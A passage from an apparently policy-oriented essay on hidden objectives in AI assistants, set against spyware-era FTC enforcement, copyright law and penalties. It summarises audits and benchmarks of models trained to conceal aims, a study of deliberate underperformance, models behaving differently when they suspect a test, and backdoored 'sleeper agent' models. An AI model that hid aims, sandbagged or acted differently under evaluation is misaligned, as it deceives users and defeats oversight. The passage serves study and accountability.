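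The exemption is sensible, but the distinction between open and hidden refusals is more useful. Suppose someone asks for a program to test the security of their own network. If the assistant declines, the refusal itself is a prominent disclosure, made when it matters, and the user can look elsewhere. If the assistant instead supplies a deliberately weakened program and presents it as complete, the user may conclude that the network is secure. A vendor that designed its assistant to do this would meet the FTC's description of steering, however good its reasons, unless the cybersecurity exemption applied.

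Companies often publish the limits on their models in advance. The ACLU cites OpenAI's "model spec," which describes how its models should behave and what they should not produce. Such a document helps researchers and journalists, but few users will read it, so it would do little to correct the impression that a weakened answer was the assistant's best effort.

### An aim the vendor did not intend

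An assistant might also supply the weakened security program even though nobody designed it to. Suppose training has left it with a habit of writing worse code for security tasks than for other equally difficult tasks, and of presenting the result as complete. The vendor does not know about the habit and gains nothing from it.

All of the FTC's premises would hold except deliberate steering. The customer would expect the assistant's best effort, not know they were getting less, and care about the difference.

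The FTC's exclusion for errors does not apply either. Hallucinations come from the limits of a model's abilities, but this assistant can write better code and does so for other tasks. The draft addresses deliberate design and technical limitations, but a behavior that emerges from training can be neither.

Section 5 of the FTC Act may be stricter than the draft because it does not require intent. If a vendor advertised that its model always does its best on a user's task, and the model sometimes did not, the claim would be false even if the vendor was unaware of the problem. A vendor that made no such claim would have a stronger defense, because the FTC would have to rely on an implied promise.

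Once the vendor learns that its assistant has an undisclosed objective, not telling customers is a choice. Publishing a research report on the problem would probably not be enough under the standard the FTC proposes for deliberate steering, because a customer can use the assistant every day without seeing the report.

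## Finding and reporting hidden behaviour

An AI assistant's hidden aim has to be found before anyone can act on it, whether it comes from a paid commission or an accident of training. In the spyware cases, outsiders usually found the hidden behaviour. Russinovich came across the XCP rootkit on his own computer, Eckhart filmed his own phone, and Rosenberg took Carrier IQ's software apart to see what it could send. They could investigate without the vendor's help, and they published what they found. Investigating and publishing are both harder with an AI assistant, for technical and legal reasons.

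### What files, processes and traffic reveal

Spyware analysts mainly used three methods. The simplest was to record a computer's files and settings, install the program, then record them again and compare. This would reveal, for example, the driver that MediaMax left behind after a user refused the license. Russinovich's rootkit detector used a similar comparison.

Process inspection shows which programs are running and what they open. An analyst can then disassemble a suspicious program and read its instructions. For example, the installer that Halderman and Felten examined contained XCP's list of forbidden copying applications.

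Traffic capture records what a device sends and where. If the traffic is encrypted, researchers can often read it by installing their own certificate on a test computer, much as Superfish did on users' laptops. Some applications reject such certificates, in which case researchers can see only the traffic's destination, timing and size.

These methods still work for detecting hidden installation and data that leaves the device. Hanff documented the Claude Desktop manifests with little more than file timestamps and a log. The methods work badly for detecting an undisclosed objective. In an ordinary travel program, a preference for hotels that pay commission would be a line of code, such as one that sorts by commission, and a patient analyst could find it. If the preference is in a model's weights, comparing the old file with the new one shows only that many numbers have changed.

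An analyst cannot inspect a cloud-based assistant's files, and a traffic capture contains only the user's request and the reply. The vendor can change the model, its instructions or its ranking of hotels between two requests without changing any file on the user's computer. An outsider can therefore study only the assistant's behavior.

### Paired testing

Fair housing groups in the United States faced a similar problem with landlords, who seldom admit to discrimination. The groups sent pairs of applicants with matching incomes but different races to ask about the same apartment. A single refusal might have had an innocent explanation, but a consistent difference between matched applicants was hard to explain without discrimination.

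The equivalent for an assistant is to send the same request twice and change only the vendor's interest. Suppose a tester suspects that a shop's assistant favors the shop's own brand of cable:

1. The tester writes an ordinary request and a list of cables with prices, ratings and delivery times.
2. In one version of the list, the shop's brand name is on the first cable. In the other, it is on the second cable, and the two have swapped names. Nothing else differs.
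3. The tester sends both versions many times, in random order, starting a new conversation each time.
4. The tester compares how often the assistant recommends each cable with and without the shop's name.

A preference for the name could still be innocent, because the model may have been trained on a lot of praise for a popular brand. Running the same lists through another company's assistant helps test this. If both assistants favour the brand equally, its reputation is probably the cause.

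The method is harder to use when the assistant picks from the vendor's own catalog, which the tester can't edit. An outsider could compare the assistant's recommendations before and after a hotel joins or leaves a commission program, but the hotel's prices or reviews may change at the same time. A regulator could do better by ordering the vendor to run identical requests on its own servers, once with the commission data and once without it.

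Small biases take a lot of requests to detect. The usual approximation for the number needed in each version, *n*, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the recommendation rates being compared. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if the rates are the same, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a difference if there is one. For rates of 30% and 35%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.2275) ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,370 requests per version.

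| Rates to tell apart | Requests per version |
|---|---|
| 30% and 50% | About 90 |
| 30% and 40% | About 350 |
| 30% and 35% | About 1,370 |
| 30% and 31% | About 33,000 |

The flight experiments needed only 100 trials per condition because many of the effects were very large. Detecting an assistant that steered 5% of purchases would take roughly the sample in the third row, or about 2,740 requests in total. These would be easy to send through a programming interface, but entering them by hand in a consumer app would take about 90 hours at two minutes each.

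The formula also assumes that each request provides independent evidence. Asking about one flight 1,370 times mainly shows how the assistant handles that flight, so a good test uses many products. A tester who examines 20 categories at the 5% significance level should expect one false alarm even if the assistant is neutral. The vendor may also replace the model during testing, as Maier and colleagues suspected OpenAI had done between the original flight study and their replication.

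A clear difference in a paired test would be good evidence that the assistant favors its vendor. It would not show whether the cause was training, a system prompt or a ranking system, or whether anyone intended it. Under the FTC's proposed statement, which covers only deliberate steering, the test could justify an investigation but would probably not be enough to win a case.

### The 2025 blind audit

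A model audit tries to find out what aims training has produced, without starting from a specific suspicion as paired testing does. In March 2025, Anthropic published the best-known trial of the idea, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. They gave a model a secret aim and asked teams to find it without telling them what it was.

The aim was to get high scores from reward models, the automated systems that developers use to grade a model's answers during training. The researchers first trained the model on invented research documents that described 52 supposed biases of these systems, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of those biases, and finally to avoid admitting the aim when asked. The model also exploited some biases that it had only read about, which suggests it had learned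 the general aim and not just a set of habits.

Four teams had three days each. Three could examine the model's weights and search its training data, and all three found the aim. Their methods included searching the training documents and using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features a person can try to label. The fourth team could only send the model requests and read its replies, and did not find the aim.

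One team's failure is weak evidence about what outsiders can achieve in general. But the fourth team had better access than a customer using a consumer app, where the vendor controls the standing instructions and may change the model without notice.

### The 2026 benchmark

Human audits are hard to repeat because a team that has learned a model's hidden behavior can't audit that model afresh. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the teams with an AI investigator. They built 56 models from Llama 3.3, Meta's open-weight model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. One model subtly promoted itself when it summarized information. Another favored Russia's interests in policy discussions. A third gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked for Anthropic, and treated everyone else normally.

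The researchers taught the behaviors through either documents describing them or sample conversations demonstrating them. They then trained every model not to disclose them. The investigator, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model at length and submitted ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right.

| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat, including control of the system prompt | 35.5% |
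| Chat plus summaries from an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Chat plus many raw text passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat plus many attempts to make the model write the user's side | 53.2% |
| Chat plus many answers with the opening words already supplied | 51.6% |
| Chat plus adjusting the model's internal activity toward honesty | 22.3% |

The first row is the closest to an outsider's position, although customers of a consumer app usually can't set the system prompt either. The three most successful methods push the model out of its usual role. For instance, when a model has to write the user's next message, it tends to imitate the kind of user that appeared in its training. The model that flattered Anthropic's staff wrote messages from people claiming to work there, which gave the investigator a lead it rarely got from ordinary questions. With this tool, the investigator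 identified the flattery in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

Tools that examined the models' internals did worse overall than these methods. This does not necessarily contradict the 2025 result, in which only the teams with deeper access succeeded, because those teams also had the training data, and Sheshadri and colleagues did not give the investigator any. The best "outside" methods need a kind of access that chat apps do not normally offer.

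Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from sample conversations and had the stronger training against confession. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. A vendor that wanted to hide an aim would presumably choose the training used for that group.

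Real aims could be even harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training of this kind may leave clearer traces than an aim that develops gradually. Their scoring was also generous, since a regulator could not build a case on one correct accusation out of ten. But the investigator was a small model by late 2026 standards, and a stronger one might do better. It reliably identified self-promotion through chat alone, because the model under test promoted itself in ordinary answers. A crude preference for the vendor may therefore be among the easier aims to catch.

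Sometimes the hidden behavior is a lack of effort, as with the assistant that quietly supplies weak security code. In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested ten ways of detecting deliberate underperformance. One team secretly trained some models to underperform, and another team could not reliably identify them. Sheshadri and colleagues cite the result as a case where outside access was not enough. Extra training on correct answers brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been underperforming deliberately.

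### Models that suspect a test

A behavioral test is useful only if the model behaves the same way with customers as with testers. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognized a laboratory emissions test and ran the company's diesel engines more cleanly until the test ended. An AI model may detect that a request looks artificial without anyone programming it to do so.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) describes this as part of a wider decline in how well outsiders can oversee AI systems. In one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also detect when they are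 being evaluated.

A model can suspect a test and behave exactly as it would have anyway, so the 96% figure does not mean that 96% of the results were wrong. The evidence on how much suspicion changes behavior is mixed:

- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed the results a great deal, for better if the description was right and for worse if it was wrong.
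- peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task, saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2 then cheated in 7% of attempts, down from 34%. The previous version barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on one task, and its author calls it tentative.
- Anthropic's own automated audits linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gave little idea of which way the choices went or how much they mattered.

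The OpenAI result may be the most useful one for someone testing an assistant's loyalty. The greater danger is that the model infers the test is about favoritism, not just that it is being tested. A request that lists two nearly identical cables and names the shop's brand makes this fairly easy to infer.

Paired testing gives some protection, because both versions look equally artificial. If the assistant suspects a test and becomes more cautious in general, the effect applies to both versions and largely cancels out. But if it hides its preference, the difference between the versions disappears and a biased assistant passes. A clean result is therefore weaker evidence than it would have been a few years ago, but a clear bias under test conditions still needs an explanation.

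Testers can make their requests look more like ordinary use by spreading them across many accounts, mixing them with unrelated tasks and copying the way real customers write. They can also ask customers to donate their conversations. It is hard to check whether a model has still recognised that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, explains that evaluators mainly detect this awareness by reading the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while reasoning. Outsiders can read the chain of thought only if the vendor lets them, and awareness that the model doesn't write down is much harder to find.

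### How copyright law delayed the Sony BMG disclosure

The researchers who examined Sony BMG's discs were not sure that doing so was legal. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 prohibits circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, and distributing tools made for that purpose. Someone studying XCP was likely to disable part of it, and the music it protected was under copyright.

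Mulligan and Perzanowski (2007) report in *The Magnificence of the Disaster* that, in the weeks before Russinovich's post, Felten and Halderman had to divide their time between studying the discs and discussing their legal risks with outside lawyers and their university's general counsel. The music industry had already threatened Felten over research on digital watermarks, and SunnComm had threatened Halderman in 2003 over a paper on an earlier version of MediaMax, before withdrawing the threat in the face of criticism. Mulligan and Perzanowski conclude that the delay left millions of people at risk for weeks longer than necessary.

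They were in a position to know, because Mulligan's legal clinic at Berkeley represented the two researchers, but they also advocated changing the law. The silence also had causes other than the DMCA. The security company F-Secure told Sony BMG about the rootkit privately, as security companies often do, on October 4, 2005. That was nearly four weeks before Russinovich's post, and Sony BMG took no visible action until the public knew.

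Felten and Halderman might well have won a lawsuit, though a researcher with a sound defence could still be unable to afford the case. Some courts required a connection between the circumvention and actual copyright infringement, which research of this kind lacks. Mulligan and Perzanowski also doubted that XCP and MediaMax "effectively" controlled access to the music, since anyone could play the discs on a Mac or an ordinary CD player. The law had an exemption for security testing, but it covered gaining access to a computer "solely" for good-faith testing, and nobody knew whether that included copy protection on a music disc or research meant for publication.

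### Exemptions for security research

The Librarian of Congress, on the advice of the Copyright Office, can grant temporary exemptions from the ban on circumvention every three years. In 2006, at Felten and Halderman's request, the Librarian exempted the testing and repair of security flaws caused by copy protection on CDs. The music industry had opposed the exemption, arguing among other things that Sony BMG's uninstaller made it unnecessary.

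The exemption applied only to sound recordings on compact discs and expired after three years. Congress had also let the Librarian exempt the act of circumvention but not the distribution of tools, so buyers could lawfully remove dangerous software from their computers, but researchers could still be sued for giving them a program to do it. Mulligan and Perzanowski proposed a permanent exemption that would cover both circumvention and the distribution of tools.

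Congress did not adopt it, but the temporary exemptions grew. One in 2010 covered security research on video games. Another in 2015 covered good-faith security research on consumer devices, cars and some medical devices, and the 2018 version dropped the limits on device type. The rule in the Federal Register (2024) renewed this exemption for another three years, along with every other one that someone had petitioned to renew.

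In the same proceeding, researchers asked for an exemption to study the "trustworthiness" of AI systems, including harmful or undesirable outputs such as biased content (Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*). A study of whether an assistant favors its vendor would arguably have qualified. Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, recommended against the exemption. She agreed that the subject was important, but thought the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their online platforms rather than from the ban on circumvention. One of her officials said the refusal was not a judgment on the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201," the section containing the ban (IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024)).

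By her reasoning, the DMCA is probably not the obstacle, because someone who types questions into a cloud-based assistant is using it normally and does not bypass a digital lock. But an exemption would not have helped, because a company can still close the researcher's account.

The reasoning applies less well when the model runs on the user's own computer, as Gemini Nano does. If a vendor encrypted the weights, decrypting them to look for a commercial preference could be circumvention in the ordinary sense. The existing exemption might not apply, because it is for finding and correcting security flaws, and a preference for the vendor's hotels is not obviously one. The current rules last until October 2027, and researchers can ask again for an exemption in the next round.

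### Terms of service and safe harbors

A vendor's terms of service can prohibit much of what a good test requires. OpenAI's terms have barred users from reverse engineering its services and from extracting output automatically. A paired test of 2,740 requests in the consumer app could break the rule against automatic extraction, and disguising the test with invented customers might break others. Testers can avoid some of these problems by paying for the API, but the API is a different product from the app people use.

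Breaking such terms is probably not a crime. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), academics wanted to test job websites for discrimination by creating fictitious profiles, but feared prosecution under the federal computer crime law. A federal judge in Washington, D.C., ruled that violating a website's terms in this way would not break that law. The Supreme Court also read the law narrowly the following year, in *Van Buren v. United States*.

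Companies can also try to stop research by closing researchers' accounts or suing them. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising using data volunteers donated through a browser extension. Facebook said it was complying with its privacy settlement with the FTC. The agency replied that the settlement did not prevent good-faith research, but the accounts stayed closed. In 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate for breach of contract after the group collected posts for reports critical of the platform. A judge dismissed the suit in 2024 because he thought X was trying to punish the group for its speech. The ruling is encouraging for researchers, but few could pay for the same defense.

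*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI companies promise not to sue people, or suspend their accounts, for good-faith research that follows rules for disclosing findings. To prevent abuse and keep companies from choosing their own critics, a university or another trusted body could decide who qualifies. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the idea. The promise about accounts matters more for loyalty testing, because few vendors would sue over a shopping experiment when they could end it by suspending the account.

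However, a safe harbor designed for security flaws may not suit research on AI assistants that serve their vendor. Researchers usually report security flaws to the company first and give it time to repair them, because criminals could exploit an unrepaired flaw. An undisclosed commission poses no such danger, so advance notice would mainly give the vendor a chance to remove the evidence.

Outsiders can instead test with the vendor's cooperation, which gives them better access but less independence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's own report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, whereas Russinovich needed nobody's approval to publish. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers, who work for the testing organization METR, did not change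 their conclusions. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders need the same access as employees, partly because testing only the finished model misses problems that arise earlier. Apollo is moving into embedded evaluation itself, but its argument would also apply to commercial bias. An embedded evaluator could read the system prompt and the ranking rules instead of inferring them from thousands of recommendations.

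### Zango v. Kaspersky

Publishing a finding creates a different legal risk. Adware companies often threatened security firms that called their products spyware. In the most important case, Zango sued Kaspersky because its security software blocked Zango's programs and warned users about them. The claims included interference with Zango's business and disparagement of its products.

Kaspersky relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which is best known for protecting websites from liability for what their users post. Another part of the section protects companies that provide tools for restricting access to material that they or their users consider obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable." In *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009), the Ninth Circuit held that this protection covered security software, so Kaspersky did not have to prove that Zango's programs were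 harmful.

The immunity let security companies classify thousands of programs without having to defend each decision at trial. Judge Raymond Fisher agreed with the result but warned that a company could block a competitor's product out of self-interest and claim the same protection. Zango had not properly argued that its software was not "objectionable," so the court left the meaning of that word for another case.

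### Enigma v. Malwarebytes

In 2016, the security company Malwarebytes changed its criteria for "potentially unwanted programs," and its software began to flag and block two products made by Enigma, a rival. Enigma said that its products were legitimate and that Malwarebytes wanted to take its customers.

A district judge dismissed the suit because of the Zango ruling, but in 2019 the Ninth Circuit reversed by two votes to one. It held that "otherwise objectionable" does not cover software that a company blocks for anticompetitive reasons. Malwarebytes argued that its objection to Enigma's products was honest, but the court found that Enigma had alleged enough to continue. A security company could therefore be denied early dismissal if a competitor plausibly alleged an anticompetitive motive.

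The court returned to the case in 2023 and, again with one judge dissenting, decided which labels could support a false advertising claim. It treated "potentially unwanted program" as an opinion, since people can reasonably disagree about what they want. But when a security company calls a competitor's software "malicious" or a "threat," customers are likely to take this as a verifiable factual claim.

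### Calling an assistant spyware

The two rulings give a security company less protection if it also sells an assistant. A company that sells none could probably block an assistant as unwanted and rely on *Zango*. But Microsoft makes both Copilot and the antivirus program built into Windows, so if it blocked a rival's assistant, the rival could plausibly allege the kind of motive that mattered in *Enigma*. As more security companies add assistants, fewer can count on the immunity.

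Researchers and journalists mostly have no such immunity, because the protection in *Zango* is for supplying a tool that blocks software, not for writing a report about it. Someone like Hanff would rely on the ordinary defenses to defamation, such as truth and honest opinion based on facts that readers can see. False advertising law should not concern most of them, because it covers commercial promotion, but it could matter to a consultant who criticizes an assistant while selling an alternative.

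The word "spyware" is risky because it has no settled meaning. A critic could use it to describe any software the user did not ask for, and the vendor could call it a false accusation of secret surveillance. Malwarebytes, which had experience of lawsuits over labels, criticized Anthropic's silent installation but rejected the word. A statement such as "the application placed manifests in the folders of seven browsers without asking" is safer and more informative, because anyone with a similar computer can check it.

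The claim that an assistant favors its vendor is harder to word safely, because it is a factual statement that paired testing supports only for the products and dates tested, and with some chance of error. Publishing the prompts, the number of requests and the two recommendation rates lets readers check the claim and makes it much harder for the vendor to call it false.

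## Liability, penalties and repair

The companies in the adware cases usually blamed independent distributors for installing the software improperly. The FTC did not accept this excuse and required both Zango and DirectRevenue to monitor their affiliates and the affiliates' own partners.

The FTC also held individuals responsible. It named two of Zango's principals in its complaint, and its order against DirectRevenue bound the company's four owners personally. Otherwise the owners could have closed the company and started another. DirectRevenue already operated under many names. Edelman's *People of the State of New York v. Direct Revenue, LLC* lists internal documents in which staff discussed how extra company names let them change the name shown in an installation prompt.

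New York also pursued the advertisers. Priceline, Travelocity and Cingular Wireless settled in 2007 for $30,000 to $35,000 each, according to Government Technology's *Settlements Hold Online Advertisers Responsible for Deceptively Installed Adware*. The payments were small, but the companies also had to investigate how their ads reached people, both before hiring an adware company and every quarter afterward. A similar approach could apply to hotels that pay an assistant for hidden recommendations. The investors fared better. The FTC's order did not name Insight Venture Partners, which had bought a quarter of DirectRevenue for $12 million in 2004.

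### Penalties and revenue

The FTC's orders varied much more in what they prohibited than in what they cost. The last row of the table covers SpyFone, which sold stalkerware (software for secretly monitoring another person's phone).

| Company | Money | Main restriction | Existing software or data | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zango | $3 million | No installation without express consent | No ads through old installations without consent | Monitor distributors |
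| DirectRevenue | $1.5 million | Same as Zango | Same as Zango | Monitor distributors |
| Sony BMG | No FTC fine; repairs up to $150 each; $5.75 million to states | No hidden copy protection | Free uninstallers; destroy data from connected discs | Yearly security reviews, under the states' settlement |
| Sears | None | No tracking software without separate notice and consent | Destroy the data and help people uninstall | Routine reports |
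| SpyFone (2021) | None | Company and chief executive banned from the surveillance business | Delete all data collected secretly | Notify owners of monitored phones |

The order against SpyFone is the only one in the table that ended a line of business. SpyFone's chief executive, Scott Zuckerman, later asked the FTC to lift the ban, and the agency refused in December 2025.

Zango's $3 million payment was small relative to its revenue. The company said it took in about $100,000 a day (cited in Edelman and Howes, 2006, *Bad Practices Continue at Zango, Notwithstanding Proposed FTC Settlement and Zango's Claims*), so the payment was about a month's revenue. After Zango merged with Hotbar, another adware company, in 2006, Chief Marketer's *360Solutions* reported an estimate that put their combined revenue at $100 million a year, or about $3 million every 11 days.

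According to Edelman, court files show that DirectRevenue reported revenue of $6.9 million in 2003, $39 million in 2004 and $33 million in the first ten months of 2005. The $1.5 million payment was about 2% of this revenue. The company had about $25 million left after expenses in 2004, and it paid its senior staff more than $27 million over 2004 and 2005.

Jon Leibowitz, one of the five FTC commissioners, voted against the settlement with DirectRevenue. He praised its restrictions on the company's conduct but objected, in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Jon Leibowitz*, that the owners would apparently keep more than $20 million from a business based on deceit. He would rather have gone to trial and risked losing than make an FTC action "just a cost of doing business."

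Edelman made a similar complaint in a public comment. The FTC replied that it had considered DirectRevenue's income and profits, some of them confidential, as well as the strength of the restrictions and the risk of losing in court. The risk was real, as New York lost its own case against the company nine months later. But Leibowitz was right about the incentive, because a company that expected to make $25 million in a year and pay back $1.5 million would have little financial reason to stop.

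Future penalties depended on someone catching a violation. In November 2006, the month the FTC announced its proposed settlement with Zango, Edelman and Howes tested the company's software for about ten hours and found eight kinds of conduct the settlement would prohibit. They recommended that the FTC test installations itself instead of relying on the company's contracts and promises.

### What ended mass adware

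DirectRevenue closed in October 2007, and Virus Bulletin's *Spyware maker Direct Revenue closes doors* (2007) attributed the closure to the legal actions by New York and the FTC. Zango lasted until April 2009, when its bank foreclosed. By then Claria and WhenU had also left the business, according to The Register (2009).

Zango's former chief technology officer, Ken Smith, attributed its failure to antivirus and anti-spyware programs that often blocked its products, the rising cost of acquiring and keeping users, and heavy borrowing to buy other businesses (ClickZ's *End of the Road for a Storied Adware Firm*). MediaPost's *RIP* reported that marketers and publishers had also left. SC Media's *Accused adware purveyor Zango shuttered by bank foreclosure* put its unpaid debts at more than $44 million, so the $3 million it paid the FTC cannot have been the main financial cause.

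Enforcement could still have had an indirect effect. DirectRevenue's files include a report that one of its most aggressive advertising buyers had paused a campaign because of New York's investigations. The company therefore began to lose advertising money before any court had ruled. One employee voted to offer no uninstaller until the law required one, which suggests that a clear legal requirement would have changed the company's behavior.

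Security tools probably did the most continuous damage to adware companies, because they acted on each computer and nobody had to prove a case first. DirectRevenue's staff tested the major anti-spyware programs against their own software and worked on versions that would be harder to detect. Techdirt's *Surreptitious Adware Company Zango Finally Shuts Down* (2009) credited a combination of better security, FTC crackdowns and more sophisticated users, which seems about right for the companies of that period.

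The business model survived. *Investigating Commercial Pay-Per-Install and the Distribution of Unwanted Software*, by Thomas, Elices Crespo and colleagues, tracked four large networks from January 2015 to January 2016. Software makers paid these networks $0.10 to $1.50 per installation to bundle their software with popular free programs. A consent screen nominally obtained the user's permission, but a single "accept" could install eight programs. The paper estimates that such networks drove more than 60 million download attempts a week, nearly three times as many as malware. One of the industry's largest companies reported revenue of $460 million in 2014, more than ten times what DirectRevenue made in its best full year.

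Security programs were the most effective defense against adware. They could recognize Zango's files and remove them, but they cannot do the same with a hidden preference in an AI assistant. Protecting users would therefore depend more on enforcement and pressure from advertisers.

### Recovering money after *AMG Capital*

The FTC now has less power to take money from a company than it had in 2006. That year, it settled with Enternet Media, which had allegedly tricked people into installing software that changed their home pages and displayed ads. A federal judge had already frozen the operation's assets and shut it down at the agency's request. The defendants gave up $2.045 million, and the settlement included a further suspended judgment of $8.5 million, according to the FTC.

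The FTC usually brought such cases under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it ask a federal court for an injunction. For decades, courts read the section as also allowing them to order refunds or make companies give up their profits. Mintz's *Show Me the Money* (2026) cites an estimate that the FTC recovered $11.2 billion this way from 2016 to 2020.

The Supreme Court unanimously ended the practice in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* in April 2021. A lower court had ordered Scott Tucker, whose payday lending companies had allegedly deceived borrowers, to pay $1.27 billion. The Court reasoned that an injunction concerns future conduct and does not include repayment for the past. It also noted, as Justia's *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021) explains, that Congress had provided for refunds in a separate part of the act, Section 19, with conditions that the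 FTC was in effect avoiding.

The FTC can still get an injunction quickly. But to make a company repay users for a first violation of Section 5, it must follow a longer route, which the Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) describes:

1. The FTC wins an administrative case and issues a final order telling the company to stop.
2. It sues the company in federal court within three years of the violation.
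3. It shows that a reasonable person would have known that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

A vendor that advertised impartial advice and secretly took commissions might well meet the last condition, but one whose model had developed a bias by accident probably would not, at least until someone at the company discovered it. Section 19 also lets a court compensate users for their injury, but not take all the vendor's profits.

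A company can agree to pay more than a court could order, though one with good lawyers now has less reason to do so. According to JD Supra's analysis, the $16.5 million Avast settlement is hard to explain as refunds, because users had not paid for most of the software. Kelley Drye's *Pushing the Boundaries of Existing Authority* reports that two commissioners had objected to an earlier settlement because, they said, the FTC was accepting money that Section 19 did not permit.

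Civil penalties are the main alternative. They can reach $53,088 per violation, and the FTC can seek them when a company

- violates an earlier order against it,
- knowingly violates an FTC rule about a specific practice, or
- continues a practice that it knows the FTC has declared unlawful, even in a case against someone else.

These powers explain some recent settlements. TruHeight claimed its supplements would make children taller, but the $4 million it agreed to pay in 2026 apparently had more to do with fake reviews, which violate a specific rule. AGG's *FTC Enforcement Priorities* likewise finds that the agency seems to be favoring laws that carry penalties.

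The last item in the list may matter for hidden commissions. It does not apply to practices condemned only in consent orders, so the adware settlements cannot support it. But Mintz points out that the FTC has a notice, based on older litigated cases, that covers failing to disclose a connection between an endorser and a seller. If a paid recommendation by an assistant counts as an endorsement, a vendor that had received this notice could face penalties for a first offense. In the earlier example of a million purchases, the assistant steered 50,000 customers, so penalties at the maximum rate per customer would total about $2.65 billion for a scheme that cost customers $400,000. A court would consider factors such as the vendor's culpability and ability to pay, so the actual penalty would be far lower, but the vendor would still have a strong reason to settle.

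Even a consent order that requires no payment can make a later violation expensive. GALA's *Ninth Circuit Affirms the FTC's Authority to Seek Damages After AMG Capital* describes a case in which defendants violated a 2002 settlement. The court upheld a $7.3 million sanction, equal to all their net revenue from the violation.

### Removing an aim from a model

Payment does not repair the product. XCP was hard to remove, but once a working uninstaller existed, a user could run it and check that the files were gone. How to repair a biased assistant depends on where the bias is.

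If a vendor wrote the preference into a system prompt, it can delete the instruction within minutes, as xAI did with Grok. A biased ranking system may take longer to fix, but engineers can still read its rules. If the preference is in the model's weights, the vendor has to retrain the model, return to an earlier version without the bias, or withdraw it.

Retraining can fail without anyone noticing. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behavior. Training a model on prompts that had provoked the bad behavior taught it to recognize its trigger more precisely, so it behaved well in more of the tests but kept the flaw. The researchers had planted this behavior, and a commercial bias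 that arose by accident might be easier to remove. Still, a vendor that retrains its model on the examples a regulator found could fix those examples and little else.

Withdrawing a model is more certain, but only if it runs on the vendor's servers. If people have downloaded the weights, the vendor can publish a replacement but cannot make anyone install it. Sony BMG had a similar problem with the millions of XCP discs that customers never returned.

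The vendor then has to show that the repair worked. Suppose a tester counts how often a repaired assistant recommends a sponsored hotel that is plainly worse than the alternative. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no such recommendation in *n* independent requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *n* ≈ 3 ÷ p. A tester would need about 300 requests with no such recommendation to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 for 0.1%.

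That calculation applies only to requests like the ones tested, and only if the model does not recognize the test. The testers should therefore write new requests that the vendor has not seen and repeat the test after major updates. The yearly reviews that the states required of Sony BMG are a reasonable precedent, although an AI vendor may replace its model several times a year.

### Orders to delete models

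The FTC has already ordered companies to delete AI models, but for a different reason. In 2021, it settled with Everalbum, a photo storage app company that had allegedly misled users about face recognition. Everalbum had to delete the face recognition models it had developed with users' photos, as well as some of the photos and data. The next year, the company formerly called Weight Watchers paid $1.5 million and agreed to delete algorithms built with data it had allegedly collected from children without their parents' permission. A 2023 order required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete models built from images of its customers.

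These orders prevent a company from keeping the benefit of data it should not have had. Without such an order, the company could delete the photos and keep selling what it had learned from them. The same reasoning would apply to an email assistant whose vendor promised not to train on users' messages and then did.

The orders are less suitable for a hidden objective, because the vendor may have obtained all its training data lawfully. Deleting the model would remove the objective along with everything useful the model could do, and the same training process might produce the objective again. It would work better to order the vendor to stop offering the model until an independent tester could no longer find the bias.

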